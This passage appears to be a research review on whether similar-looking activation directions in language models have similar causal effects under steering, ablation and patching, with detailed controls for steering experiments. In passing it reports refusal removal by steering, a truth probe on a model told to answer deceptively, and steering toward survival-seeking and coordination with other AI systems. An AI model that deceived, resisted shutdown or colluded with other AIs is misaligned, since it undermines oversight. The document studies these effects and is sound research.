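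Their framework implies that we can't deduce a direction's effect from recorded activations without further assumptions. In that limited sense, it supports the idea that only intervention can separate directions that look alike. A measure based only on recorded activations could still predict effects well in practice if models with similar training tend to use their activations in similar ways.

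## What happens when similar-looking directions are tested by intervention?

Two directions can look similar because the angle between them is small or because they separate recorded examples equally well. Most experiments that found different effects when intervening on similar-looking directions used directions that were similar only in the second way. Directions that are close in angle can also have different effects. Such cases are easy to construct but harder to find in a real model.

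### How later layers can magnify a small difference

Take again v′ = 0.95v + 0.312u, a neighbour of v with a cosine of 0.95, where u is perpendicular to v. Suppose that later layers amplify u ten times as strongly as v, so that one unit of v changes the output by 1 and one unit of u changes it by 10. One unit of v′ then contributes 0.95 through v and 3.12 through u. The u part makes up only about 10% of the squared length of v′, but it causes most of the effect. If v and u change the output in perpendicular ways, the cosine between the effects of v and v′ is

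0.95 / √(0.95² + 3.12²) = 0.29

The angle has grown from 18° to 73°. In general, if later layers amplify u by g times as much as v, they multiply the tangent of the angle by g.

The effect of steering along v′ depends on what u does. If u affects only the formality of the text, for example, steering along v′ has 95% of v's effect on the behaviour and also changes the formality a lot. If u works against the behaviour and contributes −3.12, the total effect is 0.95 − 3.12 = −2.17, so steering along v′ shifts the behaviour in the opposite direction from steering along v.

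Such a reversal is possible only if v has a weak effect before it is rotated. When the strength of a behaviour changes linearly with the activation, the effect of a direction is proportional to its cosine with the gradient, the direction in which the strength rises fastest. Rotating v by 18° can reverse its effect only if v is within 18° of perpendicular to the gradient, so its cosine with the gradient must be below about 0.31. In the example, this cosine is 0.10.

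Real networks amplify some directions much more than others. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) computed the average Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the end of the network and found that a few directions account for most of the effect. However, averaging can hide effects. If a direction raises a quantity on half of all prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, its average effect is zero.

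Sarkar and Deka also measured the same layer's unevenness with a participation ratio (the squared sum of a set of scores, divided by the sum of their squares). It was about 280, while the effective rank was about 1,990 out of 2,304. These numbers suggest very different networks. If one of the 2,304 directions had ten times the gain of the others, the effective rank would be about 1,980. If 230 directions had ten times the gain of the rest, the effective rank would be about 370 and the participation ratio about 270. The participation ratio is only a rough guide here, because Sarkar and Deka computed it from scores for autoencoder features, not from the Jacobian.

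Suppose 230 directions do have ten times the gain of the rest. A random u then has a typical gain of √(0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) = 3.3, so it contributes about 1.0 to the effect of v′. The vector v contributes 9.5 if it is one of the strong directions and 0.95 if it is not. Small errors should therefore do little harm to a vector that already steers powerfully, but they could dominate the effect of a direction that the model barely uses.

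### Vectors that are close in angle

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares many pairs of vectors with high cosine similarity. The study covers 12 tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each task and built a function vector from each template. Each vector is the average activation on prompts with 15 correct examples of the task, minus the average on prompts with 15 incorrect ones. Nadaf then tested whether a vector from one template would make the model perform the task on another.

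The cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicted accuracy on the new template. The task explained 40–59% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the model, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Nadaf also counted cases in which the cosine was above 0.80 but accuracy on the new template was below 0.40, and found rates from 35% in one Gemma model to 78% in one Mistral model.

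Many of these cases are probably not real instances of the amplification example, even though they look like it. A vector counted as working if its accuracy on its own template was above 10%, so it could count as failing on a new template without getting any worse. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, vectors for giving a word's first letter had an average accuracy of 0.357 on their own templates and 0.340 on the others. They lost little accuracy on new templates, but most of their results would still fall below 0.40. A vector's accuracy on its own template was a better predictor of its success on other templates (a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93). A direct test of the amplification example would steer with two close vectors on the same prompts and check whether only one of them works.

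### Truth directions with the same accuracy

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compares directions that are similarly accurate at separating true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on Llama-2 models' activations for true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They then tested whether the probes' directions could change the models' answers about a different subject, the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and a third statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

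A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labelled false ones.

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
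| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
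| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the difference in means from the city statements had roughly five times the effect of the logistic regression direction. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression sometimes did better. Marks and Tegmark do not report the cosines between the directions, so we know only that the directions are similar in accuracy.

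Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If w is the probe's direction and Δ the difference in means, the scaled vector is

(w·Δ)w

The length of the logistic regression vector is the length of Δ times the cosine between w and Δ, so it is shorter than Δ whenever w and Δ point in different directions. Its component along Δ is smaller still, at the length of Δ times the square of the cosine. If only that component mattered, and its effect were proportional to its size, a cosine of about 0.4 would explain the difference between 0.13 and 0.77. Comparing the vectors at equal lengths would show how much of the gap is due to direction.

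Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more accurate on the Spanish statements than probes trained on "larger than" alone. But in the smaller model, the difference in means from both sets had much less effect (0.26 and 0.53) than the one from "larger than" alone (0.71 and 0.79). Length may also explain this result. True and false statements in the two sets separate along opposite directions in that model, so combining the sets cancels part of the difference and leaves a shorter vector.

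The last two rows of the table come from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. The difference-in-means vector from this text changed the model's answers considerably, although probes trained on the text were poor at detecting truth overall and did worse than chance on some datasets. However, those probes were accurate on the Spanish statements, the only ones used for steering, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that a direction can change answers without detecting truth. For the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the model assigned to the statement. Marks and Tegmark leave open why the vector worked so well.

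Later work suggests why a model might use a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict what came next.

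### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction could represent either harm or the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by recording activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

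Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses to find out what each token represents. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests lay closer to refused harmful ones, so the activations seemed to be grouped by harm. At the end of the prompt, the same requests lay closer to accepted harmless ones, so the grouping seemed to follow the model's decision. The LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives another explanation, which recorded activations can't rule out. The later token might also represent harm, and the model might accept some harmful requests because it misjudges them there.

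Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a researcher who measured only refusals would find the two directions much alike. But Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, which makes them nearly perpendicular, at about 84°.

To test whether the directions act differently, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the model must now respond to a harmful request with a word of agreement. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the unsteered model answers "Certainly",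 and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No".

The test gives good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal words, since it made the model say "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction changes the model's judgement of the request, whereas the refusal direction changes only the reply. The evidence for the claim about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal word. If the refusal direction also made the harmless request seem harmful, a strong push towards "No" could hide that effect. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

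In a related objection, a commenter on the LessWrong post argued that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a model that refuses declines to answer. The authors replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by triggering words that models have learned to use when they refuse. They added that without the instruction to say "Certainly" or "No", the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines the request, and sometimes still answers something like "No".

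The two directions also come from different tokens, where a model might represent even the same property differently. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed this difference by computing directions for refusal and moral judgement at the same token, the one just before the answer. In OLMo-3-7B the cosine between them was 0.10. Activations at this token vary mainly in about 15 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.10 is within the range expected by chance, although it would be well above chance for random directions in the full space. Among random directions that vary in the same way as the activations, 5% of cosines exceeded 0.41 in absolute value. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low cosine as "active separation", but roughly a third of these random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular.

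Ablating the refusal direction reduced OLMo's refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed its moral judgements very little. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs, starting with a single direction for harm and then adding directions for other moral content. Swapping more directions changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals levelled off after the harm direction. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on harm and not on the other moral content, although similar swaps in a Llama model suggested that its refusals depend on moral content more broadly.

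### Parts of one direction

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, some parts of the direction may matter much more than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when labelling factual statements "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98.

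Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. One ranking used the dot product between each feature's direction and the probe's weights. The other used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

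They then ablated features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign that it had broken down.

The difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller in the robustness checks. The rates averaged 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0% over five random seeds, with 23 features in each group. They were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The shared features had more effect each time, but the probe-only features also had a substantial effect.

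Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped about half as many answers as removing 16 shared features, and a larger disturbance doesn't explain the shared features' greater effect. Removing the probe-aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, and changed the probe's own reading about three times as much.

The model does use the direction the probe found, since ablating the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The gradient was also an unreliable guide, as its top 16 features flipped only 5.4%. The best set of 16 flipped 17.6% and was chosen by combining each feature's alignment with the probe and how strongly the feature was active. This method used only recorded activations and the probe, so the failure of one passive ranking doesn't extend to all of them. The study doesn't compare whole directions that are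 close in angle or equally accurate. Its shared and probe-only features are similar in that they all align closely with the same probe.

It is also unclear how much the flips relate to truth or deception. In a closer look at 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 89% of them before any ablation. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may simply make the model more likely to say "True". All these results come from one model, one layer and one task.

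*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes by repeatedly refining a solution. Linear probes detected properties such as broken Sudoku rules with about 90% accuracy, but ablating the probes' directions had no more effect than ablating random ones. The model is not a language model, so this result shows only that a trained network can encode such information along directions it hardly depends on.

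### Steering towards an answer that is not yet readable

Directions can also steer a model when a linear readout does not detect the answer in the model's activations. Nadaf had expected function vectors to fail in these cases. He checked for the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step for scoring the next token to an activation from an earlier layer.

Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy was above 10%, and the logit lens as successful if the right token was among its top ten for more than 10% of examples at some layer. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering succeeded in 10, only the logit lens in 3, and neither in 1. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital city 88% of the time, while the logit lens found it in at most 5.6% of cases.

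This comparison is between a steering vector and a method of reading the answer, so there is no angle between similar directions to measure. It is also less paradoxical than it sounds, because a vector for naming capitals has to work for every country and so can't contain the answer "Paris". Nadaf suggests that the vector acts as an instruction, which later layers combine with the country in the prompt. When Nadaf applied the model's final scoring step to the vectors themselves, even those with over 90% accuracy mostly gave unrelated word fragments.

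The results also don't show that the information was absent, or that no linear method could read it. The logit lens is a linear readout after normalisation, but it uses the model's own output weights rather than weights trained on the activations. Nadaf acknowledges that early activations may hold information in a form the final step can't use. A trained probe might find the capital in the same activations.

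The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. For capitals, steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, but the logit lens only if it gave the answer as the very next token. After steering, the lens gave the capital in at most 7.8% of cases, although the steered model usually named it. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction. If the 7.8% figure includes that layer, as the readings without steering do, the right answers must have started later than the next token, or with a different token from the one Nadaf checked for.

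## When do interventions themselves mislead?

Steering and ablation are meant to show which directions a model uses, which recorded activations can't show. But intervening along a direction can change the behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, and can leave the behaviour unchanged even if it does.

### A patch that opens an unused path

Activation patching replaces part of the activation on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector v, one computes

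h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

This gives B's activation the same component along v as A's and leaves the rest unchanged. Even if the model then responds as it would to A, v may not carry the information that distinguishes the prompts, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

Suppose a component of the model has two-dimensional activations, (2, 0) on prompt A and (−2, 0) on prompt B, and later layers respond only to the second coordinate. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it differs between the prompts but affects nothing. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is zero on both prompts. Any difference in the model's output between the two prompts must therefore come from another component.

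We now patch from A into B along v = (0.71, 0.71). The two activations have components of 1.41 and −1.41 along v, so the patch adds 2.83v, or (2, 2), and B's activation becomes (0, 2). The output changes because the second coordinate has risen from 0 to 2. Yet patching along either axis alone doesn't change the output, and neither does replacing B's whole activation with A's, (2, 0). A and B differ only in the disconnected coordinate, by 4, and patching along v adds half of that difference to the dormant coordinate.

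Ablation has the same problem. Ablating v turns A's activation into (1, −1) and B's into (−1, 1). This changes the output even though the model never relied on v. The difference in means, (4, 0), avoids the problem here because it has no dormant part, but a vector found by gradient descent can easily have one.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly adds "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The layer-8 MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, sits between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributed little to the task. Its 3,072 hidden values feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of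 the hidden space are disconnected from the output.

Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in this hidden space that would make the model prefer the wrong name when patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in the logits. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name leads on average.

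| Patched | Reduction in lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction has no effect by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the correct name's lead. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names.

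The residual stream, where most steering takes place, is less prone to this problem. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch at that token. Makelov and colleagues also found no direction after layer 8 that left all later components unaffected. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) therefore patches the residual stream, and also chooses subspaces that vary nearly independently. In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, the components along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are always equal until the patch makes them differ.

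### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term and argue that a genuine direction can fail the test for it. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should pass. But (0, −0.4, 0.8) is a disconnected part of that direction, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5, patching along the full direction changes the output to 5, while patching along the remainder changes it only to 1.8.

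This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which makes the output exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the illusion look larger.) But the illusory direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) then passes too. This network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of any vector leaves either a multiple of that direction or nothing. The test therefore can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in the toy network. It has a better chance in an MLP with 768 outputs, where up to 768 independent directions can affect the output.

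Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too small to count, since the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers. They point out that lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the lead without changing any answer. But the average lead in this task was 3.5 in log-odds, or about 33 to 1, and reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could have learned just to produce one particular answer.

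The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither thinks the MLP carries much of the signal, since in Wu and colleagues' own experiments, patching a learned direction switched about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about whether a path that only an intervention can activate is a discovery about the network or a mistake about how it works. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but it does matter for the claim that a direction is a variable the model itself uses.

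*Parasite Features* (2026) argues that the two directions being combined need not be perpendicular, only causally unrelated. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with replacing the entire activation at the same place. Even patching the residual-stream direction has a larger effect (140.7%) than replacing the entire activation (123.6%), so optimisation may exaggerate the influence of a direction that the model really uses.

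### Activations outside the normal range

A difference in means can also activate an unused path. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-dimensional example. Class A consists of the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise, so it outputs zero for all four activations.

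The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where the unit outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network output class A. No real example of class A activates that unit. Grant and colleagues conclude that the vector works only through this hidden path, but by their numbers this is true of only one of the two B activations. The other becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates a unit that real examples of class A also activate.

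In real networks, Grant and colleagues compared normal activations with those produced by three methods: patching along a mean difference, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and learned subspace patches. All three moved activations away from their normal distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers don't respond to it, but it can also change behaviour in only some contexts, which makes the change easy to miss. Adding a training term that kept patched activations close to natural ones reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model without loss of accuracy. Grant and colleagues note that this lowers the risk of hidden paths but can't rule them out.

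Limiting the size of a change does not prevent misleading results either. In the two-dimensional example, the patched activation (0, 2) is as long as the natural ones, but no prompt produces it. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes more generally that a patch along one direction never moves an activation further than replacing it entirely would, but it can still activate a dormant path.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt exactly. There are only countably many prompts, so they reach only countably many points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points almost never leads to another. The proof covers steering vectors computed as differences in means. But it would apply equally to a vector a billionth as long as an ordinary activation, so it doesn't establish how abnormal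 steered activations are. Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that reproduced steered activations in three models, and found none that came close. They conclude that removing refusals by steering is not by itself evidence that a user could remove them with a prompt.

### Effects that later layers undo

An intervention can also mislead by having too little effect. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) steered diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise, to try to change their internal estimate of how far this process had gone. Steering in early layers mostly did nothing. Probes showed that the estimate moved at first, but by the final layers it was nearly back to its unsteered value unless the target was extreme. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes a general explanation, that successive layers pull altered activations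 back towards natural ones, and steering succeeds when it pushes them far enough to settle in a different region. This would fit the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found.

Models can also recover from steering in the text they generate. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that break off and restart their answers while the steering continues. Ablating sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction reduced these explicit restarts by 25%.

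After an ablation, other components often compensate for part of the lost effect, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these components were already active before the ablation, rather than reacting to the damage. Suppose one component adds 4 to the right answer's lead and a later one always subtracts a quarter of that signal, leaving a lead of 3. Ablating the first component also ends the subtraction, so the lead falls by 3 instead of 4, even though no new component has become active. If the later component subtracted the whole signal, the ablation would have no visible effect.

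Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that label statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right label. They set the signal in these neurons to different levels λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer, and fitted

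contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is a constant for each unit and type of statement. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units. It was negative for 52 of them, which means that they normally oppose the signal. A backup that switched on only after the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend, but straight lines predicted the contributions at intermediate levels fairly well. The units were not a random sample, because Ahmad and colleagues selected them for promoting or suppressing words related to truth.

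Some self-repair may work differently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads retrieve information from earlier text. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, while backup heads contributed more. But the backup heads did not contribute more when only their direct connections from the retrieval heads were cut, so their response must depend on an indirect route.

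A model may use a direction even if ablating it changes nothing. Ablating the direction at every layer, as Jalal-Kamali did, stops later layers from writing the same component back in, but not from compensating along other directions.

### Why nonlinear maps can match anything

One response to these problems is to search for variables encoded in any way, not only as directions. The causal abstraction framework allows this. Researchers choose a simple algorithm and look for a map between its variables and the network's activations. They then swap the value of a variable between two runs and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. The map is usually linear, so each variable occupies one or more directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

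Without that restriction, the method becomes trivial. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some invertible map matches the two. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every possible output can be reached from some activation at each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

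If every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input and look up the value of any variable in the algorithm. It can also translate each swapped combination of values into an activation that happens to produce the required answer, so the map itself carries out the whole algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the task with Mary and John, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia models. The match held on test examples not used to train the maps, although the theorem does not guarantee this for new inputs. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained.

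A linear match is informative in a way that an unrestricted one is not, but the test assumes linearity. A study that searches only for directions can show that one of them controls a behaviour, but not that the model has no other way of encoding it. If the search fails, the variable may still be there in nonlinear form. Comparing scores can't settle whether the encoding is linear, because the most flexible map will always score best. Even linear searches can be too flexible, as Hewitt's single direction with four unrelated effects suggests.

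### Controls for a steering experiment

A convincing test has to exclude several mistaken conclusions, and no single control excludes them all.

| Control | The mistake it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Crediting the direction with an effect that any push of that size would have |
| Directions from shuffled labels | Crediting the behaviour with an effect of the example prompts or the extraction method |
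| Directions matched for side effects | Calling a vector specific when it only disturbs the model more than its rivals do |
| Several strengths, in both directions | Generalising from one strength that is too weak to work or strong enough to break the model |
| Held-out prompts and other answer formats | Mistaking a preference for certain wordings or answer letters for the behaviour |
| Capability checks | Mistaking general damage for a change in the behaviour |
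| Reading the outputs | Trusting a score that has come apart from what the model writes |

A single random direction is a poor baseline because it may itself affect the behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the target behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, though the intended direction had a much larger effect.

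*SteerCheck* compared a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 control directions of each of three kinds. Directions of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so the study scaled each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1. The real vector raised the score by 4.23, while random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. No random direction matched the real vector, and neither did any direction from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. Generic effects are not always this large. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, random, label-shuffled and side-effect-matched directions all had average effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors.

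In the shuffled-label control, which swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs of examples, four of the 320 shuffled directions beat the real vector. That was enough for the real vector to fail the significance threshold set in advance. But those four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, and a quarter of all the shuffled directions had cosines above 0.5.

A control that compares the real direction with shuffled ones, made by randomly reversing the signs of some of the differences between paired examples, can be hardest to pass when the examples agree best. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector v, averaging the differences after these reversals gives a shorter multiple of v or −v. Rescaling this to the usual length restores v about half the time. Researchers who use this control should report how closely the shuffled directions resemble the real one.

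Across all 960 directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector had 73% of its effect on average. So beating random directions shows that a direction is unusually effective, but not that it is the only effective one. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, which rules out disruption as the main cause. When an experiment finds no effect, *SteerCheck* recommends adding directions of known similarity to the real one to see whether the test would have detected an effect.

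Choosing a strong dose can also make a method look better than it is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore proposes an additional test, with the dose set to the size of the natural difference between activations on correct and shuffled examples.

Changing the answer format can remove a steering effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average standardised effect of steering was 4.94 with the original answer format and zero when the answers were reversed. The vectors probably acted on both the behaviour and the answer format, since acting only on the behaviour would have preserved the effect and acting only on the format would have reversed it.

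*SteerCheck* found a similar problem by testing its vectors on pairs of prompts, where the user was wrong about a fact in one prompt and right about it in the other. Steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, in two models and on two measures. But in three of these four cases it also lowered that score when the user was right, as if the vector had made the model contradict users in general.

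Standard capability tests can miss serious damage from steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that answers from a steered Qwen2.5-7B became incoherent before its score on an instruction-following benchmark showed the problem. Scores for the target behaviour can mislead too. In *SteerCheck*, only Qwen3-14B, when scored on a choice between fixed answers, passed the test with right and wrong users. But when three people read the answers the models wrote to wrong users, they found that steering made Qwen state the correct fact only 1.6 percentage points more often, too little to distinguish from chance. Steering made the other model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, state the correct fact 17.2 points more often, although it had failed on both automatic scores.

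## Can a direction's effect be predicted without intervening?

A careful steering experiment is slow. *SteerCheck*, for instance, used 960 control directions to assess one vector. A measure that predicted the result would save most of this work. If it used only recorded activations, it would also refute the claim that only intervention can separate directions that look alike on passive measures. Researchers have tried to predict whether a behaviour can be steered at all, what else a vector will change, and which of several vectors will work best. A measure can predict one of these well without predicting the others.

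### Cosine similarity

Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* is the largest test of cosine similarity and covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj computed difference-in-means directions for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to survive, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. Raj then steered along each direction and measured how much this changed the model's probability of choosing the answer that matched each of the other six behaviours. Each added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation at its layer. The test produced 1,176 measurements, covering 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in each of the four models.

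The rank correlation between the cosine and the change in behaviour was 0.290, averaged over the 28 combinations of model and depth. To see whether chance could explain this, Raj reassigned the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways. No other assignment gave such a strong correlation, so the p-value was 1 in 5,040, or 0.000198. The link is therefore real, but a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the ranks. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the cosine and the change, the correlation was 0.042, indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore weakly predicts whether steering one behaviour will raise or lower another, but barely predicts by how much.

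Noise probably weakened the correlation, because most of the changes were small. The average change was between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points at six of the seven depths, and reached 3.6 points only at a depth of 42%. Cosines are also likely to predict effects badly because they are symmetric and effects may not be. Steering towards refusal may change sycophancy a lot even if steering towards sycophancy hardly changes refusal, but the cosine is the same in both cases.

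The cosine also compares the wrong pair of vectors. For a small push, the effect of steering along v₁ on a second behaviour depends on the angle between v₁ and that behaviour's gradient g. Raj's cosine compares v₁ with v₂, the difference in means for the second behaviour. If c is the cosine between v₁ and v₂, and k is the cosine between v₂ and g, then the cosine between v₁ and g can be anywhere in the range

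ck ± √((1 − c²)(1 − k²))

With c and k both 0.5, this range runs from −0.5 to 1. The sign is certain only if c² + k² is greater than 1, so with k = 0.5 the two directions would need a cosine above 0.87. An inner product that reflects what later layers respond to, like the one Park and colleagues use at the last layer, could be a better guide, but computing it requires more than recorded activations. Some behaviours are also easier to change than others, so a direction can have a larger effect on one behaviour than on another even if its cosine with the first is smaller.

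Cosines between vectors for the same behaviour can also mislead, because different datasets can produce similar vectors that hardly affect the model. Nguyen and colleagues steered models towards mentioning hints in their reasoning, using vectors built from three sets of questions and from all three combined. In Qwen-3.5 9B, these vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, far above chance, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three sets. This is still consistent with similar directions having similar effects, since two vectors that do nothing have the same effect.

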